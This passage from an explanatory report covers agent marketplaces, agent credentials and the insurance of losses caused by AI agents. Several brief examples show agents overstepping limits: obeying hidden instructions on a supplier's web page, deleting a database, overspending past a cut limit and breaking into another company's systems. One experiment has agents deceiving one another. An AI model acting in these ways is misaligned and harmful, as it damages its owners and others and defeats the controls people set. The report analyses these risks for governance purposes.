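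For now, customers often depend on older protections. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a conference that credit card regulations provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. Those regulations would give little help to a company that pays for servers by bank transfer.

### Who pays, and who ends up in charge?

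Small companies may find these arrangements too expensive. Suppose membership costs $20,000 a year, and one purchase in 500 goes wrong at an average loss of $6,000. The expected loss is $12 per purchase, so even if membership prevented every failure, a company would need to make about 1,667 purchases a year to recover the fee. A marketplace that already checks its sellers could spread the cost over far more purchases and reserve the slower checks for large orders.

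Shared records create a privacy risk too, since one database of everyone's negotiations would attract hackers and curious competitors. Members could keep their own logs and send the marketplace only hashes, which would let others check later that the logs hadn't been changed but reveal almost nothing by themselves. An arbitrator would see the full text only in a dispute. This works less well for detecting market-wide patterns, such as prices moving together, because the operator wouldn't see the prices.

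The companies writing the standards will also profit from them. At launch, FIDO's group on agents had chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, and its payments group had chairs from Mastercard and Visa. Nawrocki (2026) observes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps keep Google deeply embedded in the field. Reid and colleagues worry that incompatible identity systems could lock customers into one vendor.

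An open standard such as AP2 offers some protection, because a competitor can read it and build its own version. But the owner of a common system can still have a lot of power, as card networks do. In 2015 the EU capped the fees that shops' banks paid to customers' banks because it considered them too high. If a few agent platforms become as hard to avoid as the card networks, publishing the technical rules will probably not be enough, and regulators may need to require fair access.

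Free riding is most likely with incident reports. A company that admits a failure risks embarrassment, while its competitors learn from the report and may offer nothing in return. The marketplace could share reports only with members that contribute, and protect members that report honestly from fines, as aviation does. It would still have to punish members that hide serious failures, because otherwise hiding them would remain safer than reporting them.

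### Dealing with strangers

On the open internet, a company's agent may meet agents that have accepted none of these rules, and agents can be bad at spotting when other agents are dishonest. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment based on the party game Werewolf in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games. Among skilled human players, the two sides win about equally often. Companies that still want their agents to operate on the open internet can choose between two very different designs.

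The safer choice is a narrowly limited agent. The Australian hardware chain Bunnings has one that helps customers choose products. A similarly limited purchasing agent might collect quotes but be unable to place orders. The company using it would also filter out instructions hidden in anything the agent reads, cap how much it does in an hour, and hire testers to attack it. A hostile supplier could still give the agent a false quote, but a person would see the quote before spending anything.

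The alternative is a more capable agent that follows voluntary standards and looks for other agents that do the same. It could carry a digital credential from its owner and check those of the agents it meets. Technical standards for such credentials exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials to agents.

Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites. Let's Encrypt automatically issues free certificates that browsers use to make secure connections, which helped to make such connections normal. The comparison suggests that credentials for agents could also be cheap. But plenty of fraudulent websites have certificates, because a certificate only shows who controls the address. An agent's credential would similarly help to identify its owner without showing that the owner is honest.

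Withdrawing a credential is also hard when no central body knows who might rely on it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Reputation scores could supply some of the missing trust, but only if the system links every agent to a verified owner and counts all of that owner's recommendations as one. Language models that summarise reviews also tend to give praise too much weight, so the system would need to reward people for reporting bad experiences. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system that solved both problems.

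Shared tools need similar checks. Publishers can sign each version of a tool, which lets an agent reject a copy someone else has altered. But a signature doesn't make the original safe, and the publisher may not have read the code closely. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP tool servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

Nobody can stop a failure across the open internet either. Marketplaces, tool directories and identity providers would have to cooperate to halt it, and it is unclear who would be legally responsible for the business they interrupted. Each company has to set limits on its own agent instead. It might allow purchases of up to $20,000 in a marketplace that can expel dishonest suppliers, up to $500 from an unfamiliar agent with a verified owner, and none from anyone else.

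## Will insurers cover AI agents, and on what terms?

A company that lets its agent spend at most $20,000 in a marketplace has limited its loss on one purchase, but not its losses if the agent deletes a database or leaks a customer's secrets. The company may expect its insurer to cover those losses. At the end of 2026, whether the insurer will pay usually depends on a policy whose drafters never considered AI agents.

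### Policies that don't mention AI

Silent coverage is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by the large law firm Jones Day, argues that many ordinary policies should pay for AI losses. Insurers may disagree, and National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* sets out several of their likely objections.

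| What the company's agent does | Policy that might pay | How the insurer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Damages a customer's property | General liability | Harm done by an AI system is not an accident in the policy's sense |
| Gives a client bad advice | Professional liability | Relying on AI is not professional judgement |
| Screens out job applicants unfairly | Employment practices liability | The policy covers the conduct of individual people |
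| Leaks customers' data | Cyber | A recent amendment excludes some AI failures |

This uncertainty is bad for both sides, because the client learns what its policy covers only after a loss, and the insurer has taken on a risk without charging for it. Insurers may also underestimate that risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which nearly half of underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may choose clients that manage AI risk better than average, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

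### The exclusions of January 2026

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits one of the wrongs that insurers call "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of the exclusions.

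| Form | Harm from generative AI that the insurer will not pay for |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits this definition. In July, ISO confirmed it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents, CSIS reports.

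The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and National Law Review warns that this phrase is broader than most businesspeople expect. AI need not be the only cause. If an agent wrote a ladder's instructions and a customer fell after skipping half of them, the insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of AI.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could refuse cover if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved.

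The ISO exclusions probably matter less to the laptop buyer than the attention they have received suggests, since general liability insurance rarely pays for a bad purchase or a deleted database anyway. Berkley's exclusion is more worrying for this company because Berkley wrote it for specialty policies, such as those covering professional errors.

State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI. CSIS cites a report in The Information that, by April 2026, regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to do so. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of only about 41%, but a refusal rate below 1%. The approval rates may cover different insurers or dates, and many requests may have been undecided, but outright refusals seem rare.

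Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 filings by the end of July, of which 2,369 were already in force. (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number filed for general liability.) These are filings with state regulators, not policies. AIG, for example, obtained permission to exclude AI but has no current plans to do so. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and says companies should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data or professional services, that an insurer could apply to an AI claim. No court has yet tested the blanket AI exclusions.

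### Why cyber insurance may not pay

A company whose database disappears will probably look first to its cyber insurance. But a cyber policy pays only after certain events, called triggers, and the standard trigger is a break-in. The same database could disappear in three ways:

1. A thief steals an access token and deletes the data.
2. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions, and the company's own agent obeys them and deletes the data.
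3. The agent deletes the data while trying to fix a fault, as happened at PocketOS.

The thief is an intruder, so the insurer will normally pay. In the third case, the agent used valid credentials and nobody broke in, so there may be nothing to trigger coverage, as Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* argues. The second case is harder to classify because an outsider caused the damage without entering the company's systems.

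If an insurance policy defines a "user" as an employee or a contractor, it may not cover what an AI agent does. CSIS mentions advice, written with input from about 700 heads of information security, to check how a policy defines the term.

Some cyber policies are broader. In April, Cowbell (2026) launched a policy with limits of up to $10 million that also covers system failure, the cost of restoring data, and AI incidents, including unauthorised use of AI systems or access to them. A client whose agent was authorised to use the system would still have to show that its loss fits one of these categories.

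The victim of an AI agent may have better cover than the agent's owner. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the event that would trigger a policy was easy to identify because Hugging Face had an intruder. An insurer that pays for such a break-in can usually try to recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, which would start a new dispute about attribution.

### What the new policies cover

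A few insurers sell affirmative coverage, which states explicitly which AI losses the insurer will pay for. Munich Re's version has the simplest trigger. Munich Re and the client agree on an accuracy or error rate for one AI system, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. This suits the mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re insures, because someone can count its mistakes. It would suit a purchasing agent less well, because an agent that places 500,000 good orders and deletes one database would still have a very low error rate, so the policy might not pay for the loss.

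Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of insurance per client, backed by insurers at Lloyd's. Its policy covers claims over leaked data, damaged property, and an agent's wrong decisions and misuse of tools. But every item on its published list of what it covers is a claim by an outsider or an investigation by a regulator. Armilla might therefore pay a supplier whose prices the agent leaked, but the list includes nothing for a company that lost its own database.

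AIUC offers up to $50 million per client and insures ElevenLabs, whose agents it has also certified under AIUC-1.

Cowbell's new policy, which starts on 1 January 2027, fits the PocketOS case best. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes its trigger as an "AI Incident". This includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or following an attacker's instructions. Cowbell may then pay for:

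- investigating the incident, isolating the agent and restoring operations
- correcting or withdrawing the agent's wrong output
- money lost through manipulation or unapproved actions, if the client can't recover it
- usage charges that an agent runs up by repeating a task without stopping
- claims by other people, including for discrimination and physical injury.

An insurance claim for the server purchase could still be disputed. The buying agent spent $16,000 after the manager had cut its limit to $10,000, so it probably exceeded its authorised scope. But the company received $16,000 worth of servers, so its real loss may be only what it loses by reselling them, and Cowbell might argue that this does not count as lost money under the policy. The company would also have to prove which limit applied on Thursday, so the claim depends on the same records as an audit.

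*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. This generally means that state regulators do not approve the wording and state guarantee funds will not pay clients' claims if the insurer fails. Insurers can try new terms quickly this way, but clients take on more risk.

Affirmative policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover a model only if the client has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. If the vendor of the purchasing agent switched models in March, the company might be uninsured from then on without knowing it. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain, which could include any large language model. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not the much larger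 group that uses a service such as ChatGPT.

A policy's overall limit can also be higher than the amount available for an AI loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a client with $5 million of cyber cover that could claim only $500,000 of it for an AI loss.

### Pricing an agent without a loss record

Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims. They have few claims involving agents, and a record from 2024 would be a poor guide to an agent running on a 2026 model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, nevertheless proposes a detailed way to price cover for agents.

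Many of its authors would profit from a bigger market for AI insurance. Four work for AIUC (although a disclosure in the text counts three), and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's, which sells risk models. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ one author, and insurance would make their products easier to sell. Most of the rest are from universities and nonprofits. Only Trout, the lead author, necessarily endorses every claim. These interests are a reason to be sceptical of the forecast that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, though they don't make the method wrong.

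Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, and the next three adjust it. An insurer might fill them in like this for the purchasing agent, using invented figures:

| Term | Where the insurer gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Claims for similar human errors, with hostile tests to find the worst case | $6,000 per failure |
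| Probability | Tests of this agent on ordinary tasks | 1 in 100,000 orders |
| Exposure | Data on how much the client uses the agent | 500,000 orders a year |
| System | The agent's permissions and safeguards | × 0.8 |
| Sector | Office supplies, which are less risky than finance | × 1 |
| Accumulation | A charge for failures that could hit many clients at once | × 1.3 |

The expected loss is $30,000 a year. The adjustments raise it to $31,200, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to about $34,700.

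The system term gives the client a reason to improve its controls. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read material from strangers, see private data, and send messages out or make important changes. The purchasing agent reads suppliers' web pages, sees bank details and places orders, so it breaks the rule. The company could fix this by moving the bank details to a separate payment system, which might earn it a discount. Nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections.

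The probability of failure is the weak point in this calculation. By the rule of three, an agent that passes all 5,000 of its tests could still have a failure rate as high as 0.06%. On 500,000 orders, that would mean 300 failures and $1.8 million in losses, 60 times the figure in the example. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. An insurer can therefore use test scores to rank agents or reject bad ones with far fewer tests than it would need to set a premium for a good one.

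The multipliers can also count the same thing twice. If testers tested the agent with its spending limit on, the test score already reflects the limit, and the insurer should not give a further discount for it.

Trout and colleagues want developers and cloud companies to help insurers measure a client's exposure by sharing data on how often the client's agent runs, which tools it uses and whether its safety filters are on. This would be much better than guessing from the client's revenue, and car insurers already do something similar with devices that record driving. But after a loss, some of the evidence on whether the model or the client's settings caused it would come from the company that built the model.

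Estimating the severity of losses requires shared records of what past failures cost, but public incident databases rarely include costs. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a common database from their claims. American law already allows insurers to pool this information, but they tend to keep it to themselves because they hope to price risks better than their competitors. CSIS proposes that NIST run a database instead, modelled on the one for aviation. Failures that cross organisations will be the hardest to record. For example, if a web page misled the agent, the page's owner may have changed it before an investigator looks.

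### One failure, a thousand claims

The accumulation term stands for accumulation risk, the danger that one event causes claims from many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year, but regulators typically require it to hold enough capital to survive the worst year in 200.

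If the losses are independent, bad years are not much worse than average ones. The number of claims follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and in a 1-in-200 year the insurer receives 19 claims, totalling $19 million.

Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a model they all use. Each year, the model has a 0.5% chance of failing and causing a loss at all 1,000 firms, and each firm has a separate 0.5% chance of its own failure. Expected claims are still $10 million. But a 0.5% chance is one in 200, so claims in a 1-in-200 year now reach $1 billion.

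| Share of each firm's risk that comes from the shared model | Expected claims per year | Cost of a 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $19 million |
| A tenth | $10 million | $18 million |
| Half | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Half, but the policy excludes the shared failure | $5 million | $12 million |

When the shared model accounts for only a tenth of the risk, it fails about once in 1,000 years. A regulator who looks only at the 1-in-200-year loss would consider this insurer slightly safer than one with no shared risk, although a single failure of the model could cost the insurer $1 billion.

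The extra capital is expensive. Premiums cover the expected $10 million, so the insurer needs another $9 million in capital if the losses are independent and $990 million if half the risk is shared. If investors want 8% a year for providing the money, that adds $720 to each firm's premium in the first case and $79,200 in the second. Few firms would pay nearly $90,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. (A large insurer could charge less, because the same capital also backs its home and car policies, which are unlikely to have their worst year at the same time.)

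A real model failure would rarely hit every user. Suppose each shared failure hit only a tenth of the firms but happened ten times as often. The 1-in-200 year would then cost a little over $100 million, still more than five times the figure for independent failures. Trout and colleagues add that developers run several models with different weaknesses, and that most companies building on those models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it helps less when the model gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

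Firms can also share a cloud provider, a popular tool or a legal risk. Three companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A single court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for something that was lawful the day before, whichever model they used. Agents could also set off a chain reaction by responding to one another. How insurance policies should deal with that is an open question, according to Trout and colleagues.

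For now, insurers handle accumulation with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of the underlying model, which would reduce the insurer's loss in the example's 1-in-200 year to $12 million. Clients would then bear the part of the risk they can least control. The insurer would also have to show that the model was at fault, perhaps by running the same request on the model without the client's software. That test may be inconclusive because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

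Policies also need to define what counts as one loss. Suppose an agent gives the same wrong advice to 400 customers, costing each $20,000. The company's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per loss. If these count as 400 losses, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss of $8 million, the insurer pays $1 million. Insurers fought over billions of dollars after the attacks on the World Trade Center because the policies did not make clear whether the two plane crashes were one event or two.

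### Who could pay for the billion-dollar year?

A mutual in which the 1,000 firms insured one another would not solve the problem, because the shared failure would hit them all in the same year, when none could afford to help the others. The mutual that Trout proposes for model developers makes more sense, because one developer can suffer a failure that the others don't. Developers also have a greater need for cover. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

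In the American nuclear scheme, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the reactor operators share up to about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest.

Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds. Investors would put $1 billion into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If the shared failure happened, the insurer would use the $1 billion to pay claims, and otherwise the investors would eventually get it back. The money is certain to be there, but the bond is expensive. If investors wanted 5% a year above the normal interest rate, it would cost $50 million a year to cover an expected loss of $5 million. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors in an AI bond would have nothing like the century of weather records available to hurricane bond investors, and would know much less than the developers about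 what might go wrong.

Governments have stepped in when private insurers would not. Britain helped to set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombings in London, and the United States created a federal backstop in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI, which would pay only after the industry had borne a large loss itself. It acknowledges that the approach used to insure nuclear power only partly suits AI. America has about a hundred reactors, all in known places under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in every industry. Officials would have to decide which of those losses belonged to the same disaster.

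A free backstop can also make companies careless. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance scheme, which they call a straight subsidy, has done this. They want AI companies to accept security and transparency requirements in return for a backstop, and possibly to pay premiums.

They expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. No institution could insure against human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

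Some smaller losses are just as hard to insure. Money can't undo the leak of a secret, and customers who overpay because sellers' agents keep prices high may have no legal claim for a liability insurer to pay.

### Have insurers' conditions made agents safer?

Armilla provides a certificate and a risk report with each policy, and AIUC tests the agents it certifies. These measures might prevent failures, but showing this would take evidence that they made insured agents fail less. Trout and colleagues would have good reason to cite such evidence, but they rely on data from cyber insurance.

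They note that the gap in claims relative to premiums between the best and worst cyber insurers widened during the surge in ransomware. They attribute this partly to the security measures the better insurers required. But an insurer can also reduce its claims by choosing safer clients, which leaves the risky ones to others and prevents no losses. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. That comparison has the same problem if careful businesses are more likely to buy insurance.

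AIUC has also estimated that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though Trout and colleagues call the data noisy. Better models and more experienced users are likelier explanations for the fall than insurance, because almost no one had affirmative AI cover in those years.

Insurers are unlikely to learn soon from claims alone whether a safeguard works. If an insurer with 1,000 clients, 1% of whom claim each year, introduced a safeguard that prevented 30% of failures, it would expect claims to fall from ten a year to seven, a drop that could easily happen by chance. The insurer would need to follow roughly 15,000 clients with the safeguard and 15,000 without it for a year to detect an effect of that size reliably. Insurers could learn faster by pooling their data, or by counting events that are more common than claims, such as orders blocked by a spending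 limit. They could also introduce a new requirement for randomly chosen clients first, and publish the results even if the requirement made no difference.
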